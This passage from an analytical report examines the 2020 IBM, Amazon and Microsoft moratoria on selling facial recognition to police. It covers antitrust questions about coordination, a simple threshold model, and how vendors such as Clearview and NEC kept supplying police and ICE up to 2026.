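Civil liberties groups mostly welcomed the announcements and asked for more. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU's Northern California branch was glad that Amazon had acted, but said that the threat to civil rights "will not disappear in a year". The ACLU (2020) asked for a moratorium that covered all law enforcement and lasted until the dangers were addressed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called Amazon's decision a "half-step" and wanted Amazon and Microsoft to end police sales permanently.

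Both groups also objected to Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business. More than 1,300 police departments had partnerships with Ring that let them ask residents for footage. The moratorium did not cover these partnerships, which involved hundreds of times as many departments as were known to have used Rekognition.

Buolamwini commended IBM and called Amazon's decision welcome but unexpected. She was known for measuring the error rates of facial recognition systems, but she wrote that using them for mass surveillance could chill free expression however accurate they were. Her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted a national moratorium on all government use.

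Other critics saw the announcements as publicity. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's announcement "nothing more than a public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Greer expected the company to spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for rules that suited it. But she also saw the decision as a sign that the technology had become politically toxic, and credited the protesters for that. Gomez included Amazon's call for regulation among the corporate gestures he described as "performative at best".

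Critics made a similar complaint about IBM, which trailed its competitors in the business it was leaving. Bernoff, in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, thought IBM's moral position was also practical, since it avoided possible lawsuits and boycotts. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, conceded that people could question how much money IBM was sacrificing, but argued that its exit immediately put pressure on other companies. The small sums involved make the publicity explanation plausible for all three companies, but Selinger could still be right, because an announcement can put pressure on rivals even if it costs the company making it almost nothing.

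The objections from industry were about public safety. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank, said that the lack of consistent national rules would delay a valuable tool and slow investigations. Jason Sierra, sales director at Seven Technologies Group, a UK supplier, accepted the need for regulation but warned that limiting police use would "only allow crime to flourish", according to Jacques (2020), in *Suspending police use of facial recognition technology could 'allow crime to flourish'*. Neither man offered figures, and the warning applies better to a general ban than to the moratoria, which left police free to use other vendors, including Clearview AI, which said it would continue supplying them.

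Police representatives also complained of hypocrisy. When Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021, Bill Johnson, executive director of the National Association of Police Organizations, accused it of "pandering to public opinion" while it profited from storing officers' body camera footage (McGrath, *Why Amazon’s indefinite ban on facial recognition isn’t a real win*).

Microsoft faced a more serious threat from Washington on 12 June, when Richard Grenell, recently the acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that the government should bar it from federal contracts because of its decision. President Trump retweeted him. Losing federal work would have cost Microsoft far more than its decision on police sales, because it was not selling facial recognition to police and its cloud customers included the Defense Department. Smith played the threat down on 18 June, saying "It was a tweet"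 and adding that he had not spoken to the president since.

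## Whether the three companies acted together

The three companies' announcements were parallel conduct, meaning that rivals did the same thing at about the same time, whether or not they had agreed to. Their reasons are harder to establish. Companies that stop selling because the public is angry may start again when the anger fades. If they have also exchanged promises, they have another reason not to resume sales, but they may have broken United States law.

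### Pressure, response or agreement

Three explanations are possible:

- Common pressure: each company would have made much the same announcement at about the same time even if it had never heard of the others' announcements.
- Response: at least one company acted when it did, or in the way it did, because a rival had already acted in public. Nobody had promised anybody anything.
- Agreement: the companies exchanged assurances about what they would do, and each held back at least partly because of those assurances.

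The moratoria would be a case of coordinated restraint if the companies had agreed to them. The agreement could have been unwritten or even unspoken, but each company would need to have understood that the others were committing themselves. A company that acts on its own guess about what a rival will do is only responding to that rival, even if the guess is right.

More than one explanation can be true. For example, the protests might have persuaded Amazon to stop selling to police, while IBM's letter determined the day it stopped.

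### The evidence from that week

IBM went first, so it cannot have been responding to the other two announcements. The protests cannot fully explain its decision either, because IBM said it had reached the decision over a period of months, and George Floyd had died only two weeks before the letter. The protests and the police reform bill introduced on the day of the letter probably influenced when and how IBM went public.

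Pressure on all three companies explains much of Amazon's decision. According to Biometric Update, people had been worrying for a week that police might use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. In its post, Amazon attributed the timing to Congress's apparent readiness to regulate and did not mention IBM. City A.M.'s *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police* noted that a House committee had held several hearings on the technology without introducing a bill. But Amazon had resisted pressure since 2018, when it told campaigners that nobody had reported any police abuse of the software, and it gave way two days after IBM's letter. IBM's exit may well have made Amazon's refusal harder to defend, although no public evidence shows how Amazon's executives reached their decision.

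The evidence that a company was responding to the others' announcements is strongest for Microsoft. After Amazon announced its moratorium, the ACLU and other campaigners turned to Microsoft, and the next day Brad Smith's interviewer asked whether Microsoft was going to "take a stand", according to Fox News' *Following Amazon, Microsoft will no longer sell facial-recognition software to police* (2020). In the transcript that Bekker published, Smith said it was important to recognise what IBM and Amazon had done, which was "obviously similar to what we are doing". So he knew about both announcements and wanted listeners to see Microsoft's as similar.

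Smith also said that Microsoft had been working on the issue for two years and had no police customers because of its own principles. He had been discussing the subject in public since 2018, in his essays, in a speech recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), and in an interview broadcast by the Pennsylvania radio station WPSU (2019). The rivals' announcements could therefore explain why Microsoft made a public promise that Thursday, but not why it had no police customers. The newspaper's schedule may also have influenced the date, since Smith made the promise at a live event.

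News reports tended to present the three decisions as a chain. Fortune (2020) wrote in its daily newsletter that Microsoft had followed Amazon, "which followed IBM". The order is correct, but it does not establish that one decision caused the next.

There is better evidence that one company's withdrawal changed what people expected of the others. On the day of Smith's interview, Bailey (2020), in *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*, called the two companies' decisions inadequate and wanted them to join IBM in abandoning the technology altogether. If IBM had not withdrawn, no stricter decision by a direct competitor would have made Amazon's year-long suspension look weak that week.

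The moratoria differed in length, which is evidence against an agreement, because a company that wanted assurances from its rivals would want to know above all how long they would stop selling to police. This evidence is not conclusive, since rivals can agree to different terms. But an agreement that let Amazon resume sales after a year while binding Microsoft until Congress acted would have been a bad deal for Microsoft.

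Vanian, Bekker and City A.M. mention no direct contact between the three companies. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the reporters wrote within hours of the announcements, and companies that had talked privately would have had legal reasons to keep quiet.

### A model without an agreement

A simple model shows how a series of withdrawals can happen without any promises. Suppose a company stops selling to police when the damage to its reputation from continuing exceeds the revenue at stake. The damage grows as rivals stop, because critics can concentrate on the companies that remain and point to the ones that have left. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

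reputational cost of selling = 2 + 2 × number of rivals that have stopped

Four invented companies differ only in how much revenue they have at stake.

| Company | Revenue at stake | Reputational cost when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Stops first |
| B | 3 | 4, after A has stopped | Stops second |
| C | 5 | 6, after A and B have stopped | Stops third |
| D | 20 | 8, after A, B and C have stopped | Keeps selling |

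Companies can stop selling one after another without talking to each other, if each follows the news. For example, B might stop only because A had, and C only after both A and B had, while D would keep selling until ten rivals had stopped. The outcome would look much like June 2020, when three companies not known to do much business with police withdrew one after another, while vendors that depended on police customers kept selling. The Wall Street Journal podcast *Why Police Could Still Be Using Facial Recognition, Despite Big Exits* (2020), released the following week, noted that other major suppliers had made no such commitments.

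The model may also explain why nothing happened for two years and then three companies acted within a week. Suppose the starting cost was 0 before the protests. A would have kept selling to earn its 1 unit of revenue, and the others would have had nobody to follow. When the protests raise the starting cost to 2, they directly stop only A, but A's exit stops B, and the two exits together stop C.

But common pressure alone could produce the same outcome. If the protests had raised the cost to 6 for every company, and rivals' decisions had added nothing, A, B and C would all have stopped anyway. They might still have announced it on different days, because some companies take longer to decide. The order of the announcements therefore doesn't show whether the companies responded to one another or only to common pressure.

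The model also does not explain why Microsoft went last. Microsoft said it had no police sales, so if only current revenue mattered, it should have gone first. The stakes must therefore include sales that Microsoft hoped to make later, and perhaps its relations with government customers. Nobody outside the companies can quantify those, so the model shows what was possible but cannot be tested against what happened.

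It also assumes that a company gains nothing when a rival leaves. Suppose instead that each departure brings every remaining seller 1 unit of extra business. After A stops, B has 4 units at stake and C has 6. Each faces a cost of 4, so both keep selling and only A stops. This effect probably mattered little in June 2020, because IBM left hardly any business behind for Amazon or Microsoft. In a more lucrative market, the customers a company abandons could give its rivals a reason to stay.

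An agreement makes a difference when no company is willing to stop first. Suppose there are only two companies, and each earns 3 units from selling. Neither stops, because selling costs each of them only 2. But if both had stopped, going back would cost either one 4, which is more than the 3 it would earn. Each would stay out as long as the other did, so exchanging assurances could be enough to make both stop. In June 2020 IBM was willing to go first, so the others could follow without an agreement.

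### How US courts infer an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It does not apply to companies that make the same decision independently, so courts have to distinguish agreements from other kinds of parallel conduct. Most of the leading cases are about prices or access to customers, but the test for an agreement would be the same for a joint refusal to sell.

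In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a new suburban cinema in Baltimore sued several film distributors. It had asked each of them separately for newly released films, and all had refused for much the same reasons, including that the cinema drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's. There was no direct evidence of an agreement. The jury found for the distributors, and the Court upheld the verdict. It said the crucial question was whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A jury may treat parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but the behaviour does not prove one and is not an offence in itself.

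The distributors lost an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), because of a letter. The manager of two Texas cinema chains had written to eight distributors, which together handled about 75% of first-class feature films in the country. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had already had their first run, and stop showing those films in double bills. Most of these cinemas charged 15 cents or less. Each letter listed all eight distributors as addressees, so they all knew that their competitors had received the same demand. The distributors went on to impose the restrictions, and the Court found that the evidence supported an inference that they had acted together. It held that a company joins an unlawful conspiracy if it accepts an invitation to take part in a plan to restrain trade, knowing that the plan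 calls for joint action.

In June 2020, the closest equivalent to that letter was the campaigners' public appeals, which named several companies at once. But one of the campaigners, the EFF, wanted Amazon and Microsoft to end police sales permanently, and neither did. IBM's letter was even less similar, because IBM addressed it to members of Congress and did not ask other companies to stop selling.

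The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) is the closest of these judgments to the present question. Customers accused the regional telephone companies of conspiring to keep new competitors out and to stay out of one another's territories. They had no direct evidence and relied on the companies' similar behaviour. The Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents. It ruled that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough, and that a complaint has to include facts that suggest an earlier agreement. The telephone companies' behaviour had an obvious alternative explanation, since they had all been monopolies and each was protecting its own territory.

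In a footnote, the Court cited a description of what would suffice, namely behaviour that would probably not result from chance, from "independent responses to common stimuli", or from "mere interdependence unaided by an advance understanding among the parties". This separates all three explanations, since common stimuli correspond to common pressure, interdependence corresponds to response, and only an advance understanding is an agreement.

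The footnote also gives an example that both sides accepted as suspicious, in which several competitors make complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. The moratoria were unusual and close together, but they were not simultaneous, their terms differed, and the largest protests in years gave the companies another reason to act.

Two justices dissented from the decision to dismiss. Justice Stevens pointed out that the telephone companies' behaviour was just as consistent with an illegal agreement as with independent choices, and he wanted the companies to answer the accusation under oath. But he agreed with the majority that parallel conduct is lawful if the companies acted independently. His objection also applies to June 2020. Nobody has published the internal emails that could settle whether the three companies had an agreement,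 and a court's finding of too little evidence would not prove that they had none.

### Applying the plus factors

Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for the additional facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. One of the most important, which the trial judge in the telephone case looked for, is that the companies acted against their apparent economic interests. If a decision would make sense for a company only if its rivals did the same, the company may well have had assurances from them.

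The moratoria do not seem to have required an agreement. As far as the public record shows, they cost the companies very little, so each company had reason to adopt one to escape criticism, whatever its rivals did. Amazon may have had undisclosed police customers, which would make its loss larger, but probably not so large that only a secret promise between the companies would explain its decision.

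Private communication between competitors is another plus factor, but there is no public sign of any between the three companies. Belonging to the same industry groups would not make up for this. In the telephone case, the U.S. Supreme Court mocked the idea that trade association membership was a reason to suspect a conspiracy.

Smith's comments about IBM and Amazon would also be weak evidence of an agreement. The telephone customers had quoted Richard Notebaert, the head of one company, who said that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court looked up the newspaper articles and found that he had also called the economics of such competition "nuts", which was an ordinary business reason for staying out. Smith's comments can also be explained innocently, because the decisions he discussed were already public and a company can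 praise its rivals without having a private agreement with them.

Amazon's sudden, unexplained reversal after two years of refusals is the fact that most suggests an agreement. But that week's protests, IBM's announcement and the bill in Congress can explain the reversal without one. On the public evidence, a conspiracy claim against the three companies would probably fail at the same stage as the one against the telephone companies.

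### Why a pact could have been illegal

If the companies had agreed with one another to stop selling to police, their good intentions might not have protected them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers' society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act and refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. Companies that defended an agreement to withhold facial recognition on the grounds that it was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

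The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) is closer still, because it involved suppliers who jointly refused to serve a government until it changed the law. Washington, DC, paid private lawyers $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. In September 1983 around 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised the fees. Within two weeks the courts were close to collapse, and the city council unanimously approved $35 an hour.

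The Court found a plain violation of antitrust law, even though it was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that poor defendants got better representation afterwards. It also rejected the defense that the lawyers had been seeking legislation, noting that companies could otherwise excuse any boycott by claiming that it was meant to "spur legislative action". Microsoft's moratorium, which was to last until Congress passed a law, would have been legally vulnerable if Microsoft had agreed on it with Amazon.

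IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could, without this risk, have jointly asked Congress to ban sales to police. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision that the same judgment discusses, competitors do not violate the Sherman Act merely by trying to influence legislation, even if they want a law that will hurt their rivals. Agreeing to stop selling to police until Congress acted would have been far riskier.

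A court might not have condemned such a pact. The Court contrasted the lawyers, who wanted more money, with Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants was constitutionally protected. The residents were customers seeking equal treatment, and they did not stand to profit from reduced competition. Technology companies that withheld a product over racial bias would have a stated aim similar to the residents', but they would be competing suppliers, as the lawyers were. Their motives would also be open to question if, like Microsoft, they wanted a law that could benefit them commercially. A cautious company lawyer would have advised against the pact and against any conversation that might look like one.

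### Smith's warning

Smith said that if all the responsible companies in the country were to "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", the result would not necessarily serve the national interest or the lives of Black Americans. He added that Congress had to act, not just technology companies.

Fortune connected the remark with China, where it saw little concern about privacy or racial profiling. But Smith was talking about sales to American police, and "cede" slightly overstates the three companies' position, since they had never held much of that market.

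Smith had argued since 2018 that only a law could bind every supplier, and the model illustrates why. Company D has 20 units at stake, and three rivals' withdrawals raise its cost of selling to only 8. Further public criticism might never stop it, whereas a legal ban would apply regardless of how much it cared about its reputation. Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* took Smith to mean that the three companies' moves would be less effective unless others made similar ones.

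Smith's warning is also evidence against a pact. He presented the withdrawals as inadequate, and possibly harmful, unless Congress stepped in. A company that had secured promises from its main rivals might be expected to tell the public that the industry was dealing with the problem.

Most likely, the three companies made their announcements because they faced the same pressure, and at least Microsoft made its announcement sooner because its rivals had already made theirs. IBM's announcement probably influenced Amazon too, though the evidence for this is mostly the timing. There is no public evidence of an agreement, so the moratoria were parallel conduct and do not show that rival technology companies can coordinate restraint. As far as is publicly known, each company could resume sales to police without breaking a promise to the other two.

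## Why police could keep buying, 2020 to 2026

Specialists such as NEC already held most police contracts for facial recognition before the IBM, Amazon and Microsoft moratoria of June 2020. Police kept buying the technology afterwards and some vendors grew, but there is little sign that any agency turned to a vendor because of the moratoria. A vendor could grow without taking a single customer from Amazon, so this growth doesn't establish the common account that smaller vendors replaced the three companies.

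### The vendors that kept selling

In the weeks after the announcements, Clearview AI, Germany's Cognitec, Japan's Ayonix and Australia's iOmniscient told CNN that they would continue to sell to police. NEC said in a statement that it was "committed to continuing to partner" with law enforcement.

NEC, Cognitec and Clearview had larger American businesses than Ayonix and iOmniscient, which Biometric Update counted among companies with a handful of US law enforcement customers each. Ayonix said it had 60 to 70 police contracts, only some of them in the United States. When Vice polled facial recognition companies, most did not answer, and none of the few that replied said it sold to American police.

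The vendors that kept selling to police did so mainly for the money. Nick Ingelbrecht, the Gartner analyst, told CNN that facial recognition was these companies' "bread and butter" and that they had much more to lose than Amazon or Microsoft. Sadi Vural, the chief executive of Ayonix, called police departments "good customers" and saw no reason not to supply them. In the threshold model of the previous section, these vendors resemble company D, which has so much revenue at stake that it keeps selling even when its rivals withdraw.

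They also had less to fear from public anger. CNN noted that they had lower profiles than Amazon or Microsoft, and they sold mainly to governments, airports and other organisations, so a consumer boycott would hardly have hurt them. No executive gave this as a reason, but it would help explain why NEC could say in the same statement that it grieved George Floyd's death and would keep its police contracts.

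Some vendors thought their products were better than the ones their rivals had withdrawn. Vural wrote that the three big companies' decisions reflected the limits of their own algorithms on people with different skin colours, and claimed that Ayonix's way of collecting face images gave better results across races. NEC said that police should be able to use "thoroughly tested and validated" technology. NEC had done well in US government tests, but good results do not rule out wrongful arrests. The Michigan State Police system that falsely matched Robert Williams used two algorithms, one of them NEC's.

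Rustom Kanga, the chief executive of iOmniscient, objected to the moratoria. He supported the protests and thought some American officers "unduly brutal", but he called the brutality a "management issue" that taking technology away would not solve. Elke Oberg, Cognitec's marketing manager, said that police should use facial recognition only to generate leads, and that the company had stopped offering software for identifying suspects in the field, although its website still listed the product.

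### What Amazon's police users did next

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, is the only police agency known to have lost a working product in June 2020, and it did not replace that product. In a statement dated 10 June, the office said it was ending its facial recognition programme in response to concerns from the community and from Amazon. It acknowledged that it could look for another provider, but said it had "concluded discontinuing the program best matches community values". News reports had described the decision as an indefinite suspension. The statement was still on the office's website after December 2021, so the decision lasted at least 18 months.

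Orlando, the other US agency known to have tested Rekognition, had given it up before the moratorium, so neither case supports the claim that Amazon's customers switched to other vendors. But two agencies are a tiny sample, and Washington County was unusual. Its use of Rekognition had been in the news for two years, which gave the sheriff a reason to stop that an agency with less publicity would not have had. It had also been paying only a few dollars a month, and a contract with a specialist vendor would probably have cost far more. If Amazon had other police customers, they may have switched.

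An agency that has no vendor can also ask another agency to run its searches. Some police departments did this after their cities banned facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. San Francisco's police asked a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City, without success. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests. Nearby Leander had no ban, and its police had access to Clearview AI. These departments were getting round laws, but a department that had lost Rekognition could have done the same, though there is no evidence that Washington County did.

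### How Clearview found its customers

Clearview AI, a small New York startup founded in 2017, is the best candidate for a vendor that filled a gap left by the moratoria. It grew, and it sold mostly to police. But its product was quite different from Amazon's Rekognition because it came with a gallery of photos copied from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other websites. By early 2020 Clearview said it had more than 3 billion photos, about 10,000 times as many as Washington County had loaded into Rekognition.

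Those photos included people the police had never arrested, which is why agencies that already had facial recognition bought Clearview. Chicago's police had software from DataWorks, which searched local mugshots. "If there's no match [on DataWorks], we try Clearview," a police representative told BuzzFeed News. The department paid $49,875 for 30 people to use Clearview for two years, or about $830 per person per year. Chicago used Clearview alongside DataWorks, so Clearview could win the contract without another vendor losing one.

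Clearview spread mainly through free trials, most of which lasted 30 days. The company offered them to individual officers with police email addresses and encouraged those officers to invite colleagues, so managers often did not know their staff were using Clearview. New York Police Department officers ran more than 11,000 searches, although the department had no contract with the company. The police department in Raleigh, North Carolina, had been a paying customer but stopped using Clearview when the company would not fully comply with an audit. Some Raleigh officers then kept using it by signing up for free trials.

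In February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained internal Clearview records that listed about 2,900 institutions. Of these, 2,228 organisations in 27 countries had at least one account and had run at least one search, for a total of nearly 500,000 searches. The list included more than 200 companies as well as police, and most of the organisations were on free trials. Clearview's public claims differed from these figures, and later figures measure other things.

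| Date | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 600 | Law enforcement agencies working with Clearview | Company claim |
| February 2020 | 2,228 | Organisations of all kinds that had run a search | Leaked company records |
| February 2020 | Nearly 500,000 | Searches by those organisations | Leaked company records |
| June 2020 | 2,400 | Active accounts from law enforcement agencies, some of them free trials | Wall Street Journal report |
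| March 2023 | Nearly 1 million | Searches for US police | Company claim to the BBC |

These figures show that Clearview was already widespread before the moratoria. The Wall Street Journal published its count of 2,400 within days of Microsoft's announcement, too soon for many of those accounts to have come from Amazon's former customers. None of the figures is a count of paying police agencies, and they can't be read as a trend, because the leaked search count includes shops, banks and foreign agencies, while the 2023 claim covers only American police.

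Some agencies were already using Clearview before the moratoria began in June 2020. Seattle detectives had used it since at least September 2019, apparently in breach of a city ordinance, according to the ACLU of Washington (2020). Nashville's airport police started in May 2020, as Pipitone reported in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which Microsoft had pursued as a customer in 2017 and 2018, had run about 2,000 Clearview searches by February 2020.

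### Clearview's growth after June 2020

Clearview grew after the moratoria. Poulson reported in *U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Division purchased more Clearview AI licenses* that Clearview received more than five times as much from unclassified federal contracts in the first two and a half years of the Biden administration as in all four years of the Trump administration. Most of the money came from one $1.5 million contract with the investigations division of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Army's criminal investigators placed four orders of $15,000 to $18,000 each.

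This growth is hard to attribute to the moratoria. ICE began a paid pilot with Clearview in June 2019, a year before Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition. Amazon and Microsoft had also not said that their moratoria covered federal agencies, and neither is known to have had a federal law enforcement customer. Clearview was also a new company during the Trump administration, so its federal income started from a low base and a large percentage increase was easy to achieve.

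State and local sales would be better evidence, because Amazon and Microsoft had clearly given up those customers. In January 2024 Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said that this part of the business had been "growing quite quickly", according to Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market*, but he gave no numbers. He also said that many federal customers had by then worked through their privacy and training policies, which would explain some of the federal growth independently of the moratoria.

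Federal agencies kept buying facial recognition in 2026. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a company profile with a list of news stories, records a new contract with an Army special forces command, Customs and Border Protection's adoption of Clearview for its targeting operations, and a State Department plan to buy licences for police in Colombia. Clearview now claims to have more than 70 billion images.

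The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency with its own police, wanted six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations that year. It published a sole-source notice, which announces a plan to buy from one named supplier without competition (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Few other suppliers let an agency search billions of photos from the internet, and Amazon, Microsoft and IBM never did. Clearview would probably have won most such customers even if all three had kept selling to police.

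### Lawsuits and penalties

The law restricted Clearview's sales more than its rivals' example did. An Illinois statute forbids companies to collect biometric data, such as face templates, without notice and written consent. David Mutnick sued Clearview under it in January 2020, and that May the company told the court that it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers and of every organisation based in Illinois. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition* reported that more than 105 Illinois organisations had used Clearview, most of them local police departments. Many had probably only tried it, but the law still cut off far more police departments than the three moratoria are known to have cut off a month later.

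In May 2022, Clearview settled a separate case that the ACLU had brought under the same statute. The company agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private businesses access to its database. It also agreed to stop offering free trials to individual officers without their employers' approval. It could not serve state and local agencies in Illinois, including police, for five years, but it could still sell to police elsewhere in the country.

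Clearview became dependent on government customers when it gave up private ones. Suspending sales to police would have left it with hardly any business, whereas Amazon could suspend police use of Rekognition and remain one of the world's largest companies.

Mutnick's case became part of a group of class actions, which proved harder to settle. Clearview could not easily pay millions of people in cash, so it offered them a 23% stake in the company, to be paid out if it went public or was bought. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* reports an estimated value of $51.75 million for the stake, which implies a value of about $225 million for the whole company. The people whose faces Clearview had copied would have gained most if its business prospered. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that this in effect made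 them endorse the conduct they were suing over. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

A district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but a federal appeals court threw it out on 13 July 2026. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the judges objected to the procedure but accepted in principle that Clearview could pay with a stake in itself and that the deal did not have to restrict its conduct. The case went back to the district court, so Clearview again faces the claims it had settled.

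Regulators abroad were stricter. Clearview left Canada in July 2020, and in February 2026 an appeal court in British Columbia upheld a ruling that the company's data collection had broken the province's privacy law. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Collecting such fines from a company with no European business is difficult. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech feature on face search companies, Vlačihová called the Clearview case a test of how Europe enforces its data protection law, and thought the test was going badly.

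Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and served it with an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to do either. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days from 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges had to consider whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, which would bring it under British law, or whether only its customers do. Clearview argues that if only its customers do, the law does not apply, because it is serving foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replied that working for a foreign state does not exempt a private company from the law.

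The fine may be a smaller risk to Clearview than an order to delete data, which the company argued could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Its argument is plausible if it cannot tell which of its billions of photos show people in Britain.

These foreign cases did not stop Clearview from selling to American police, and they may have made those sales more important to the company. Ton-That said in 2024 that it had no plans to enter Europe or to set up in Britain, Canada or Australia. Most of the recent US state privacy laws did not cover its sales to law enforcement either.

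### NEC and the Mobile Fortify app

NEC kept its promise to continue working with law enforcement. Its software now supports Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE officers use to photograph and identify people they stop. This is one of the most disputed uses of facial recognition in the United States. The app can also take contactless fingerprints and read identity documents. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reported that an officer can compare a face with 200 million images and see the person's name and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

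ICE's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), publishes a list of its AI systems, the *AI Use Case Inventory*. According to the list, the app sends each photo to Customs and Border Protection, which runs the matching software and uses NEC as its vendor, and ICE "does not contract directly with NEC". If NEC had promised in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to ICE, this arrangement would not have broken the wording of the promise.

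The app had been in operation since 20 May 2025, but the inventory still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and independent review as "in progress". NEC had said in 2020 that the technology police use should be thoroughly tested. Its algorithms had done well in government laboratory tests, but those tests did not measure how well they work on photos that officers take on the street with a phone.

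ICE had used the app 100,000 times in the field by early February 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. That is around 12,000 times a month. In 2016, 242 agencies together ran roughly 8,000 searches a month through Pinellas County's system. WIRED also reported that the app cannot reliably verify who a person is.

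With Mobile Fortify, NEC does not seem to have taken business that Amazon had refused. Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE, but there is no firm evidence of a sale. The app uses matching systems that DHS had been building for years to check travellers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE extended them to street stops in 2025 because the government had made deportations a priority, and ICE would have had the same systems if Amazon had never announced a moratorium.

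ICE also planned to offer a version of the app to local police, potentially at more than 1,000 agencies, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained and Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) described. An officer would scan a face against more than 250 million federal records, and the app would display either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. Local departments could then search faces without buying from a vendor, so a company's refusal to sell to police departments would not affect them.

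### Calculating leakage

How much total use falls depends on the withdrawing companies' share of supply and on leakage, the share of withheld sales that other suppliers take up:

fall in total use = withdrawing companies' share × (1 − leakage)

Suppose police run a million searches a year, 50,000 of them (5%) with software from the companies that withdraw. If police switch to rivals' software for 80% of those, they still run 40,000 of them, and total use falls by 10,000 searches, or 1%.

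That sum leaves out growth. Suppose police demand would have risen by 20% over the next year anyway, with every supplier growing at the same rate.

| Searches per year | Before | One year later, without moratoria | One year later, with moratoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing companies | 50,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Rivals | 950,000 | 1,140,000 | 1,188,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,188,000 |

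Of the 238,000 searches the rivals gain in a year, 190,000 would have come to them anyway, and only 48,000 come from the companies that withdrew. The moratoria reduce total use by 1% compared with what it would have been, even though the total is almost 19% higher than the year before. Growth at Clearview or NEC after 2020 is therefore very weak evidence about leakage.

The three companies probably withdrew much less than 5% of searches in practice. Apparently none of Washington County's searches moved to another vendor, since the sheriff's office did not look for one, but the county ran only about a thousand searches a year, too few to noticeably affect any national total. Unless Amazon had many undisclosed police customers, the moratoria could not have reduced existing use by much, even if no searches moved to other vendors.

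Leakage from future sales may have been high or low, depending on the buyer. A state police force that invites bids for a new system has already decided to buy one. If Microsoft does not bid, NEC or Idemia wins, and the police run about as many searches as they would have with Microsoft's software. Leakage is then close to 100%, although the police may pay more because they receive fewer bids. Amazon's service could attract a small department that would never have invited bids, because an employee could set it up for a few hundred dollars. If Amazon withdraws, such a department may go without facial recognition. Washington County fits the second pattern, and Amazon's moratorium may have prevented more searches among departments that had not yet signed up than among those that had.

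A count of searches also does not show changes in which photos police search. A department that replaced Rekognition with Clearview would go from searching its own mugshots to searching billions of photos of people, most of whom had never been arrested. Total searches might fall by 1% even as many more people were exposed to a false match.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured the moratoria's effect. Ingelbrecht told CNN at the time that they would do little to reduce police use. The public evidence supports his informed opinion, but he offered no estimate.

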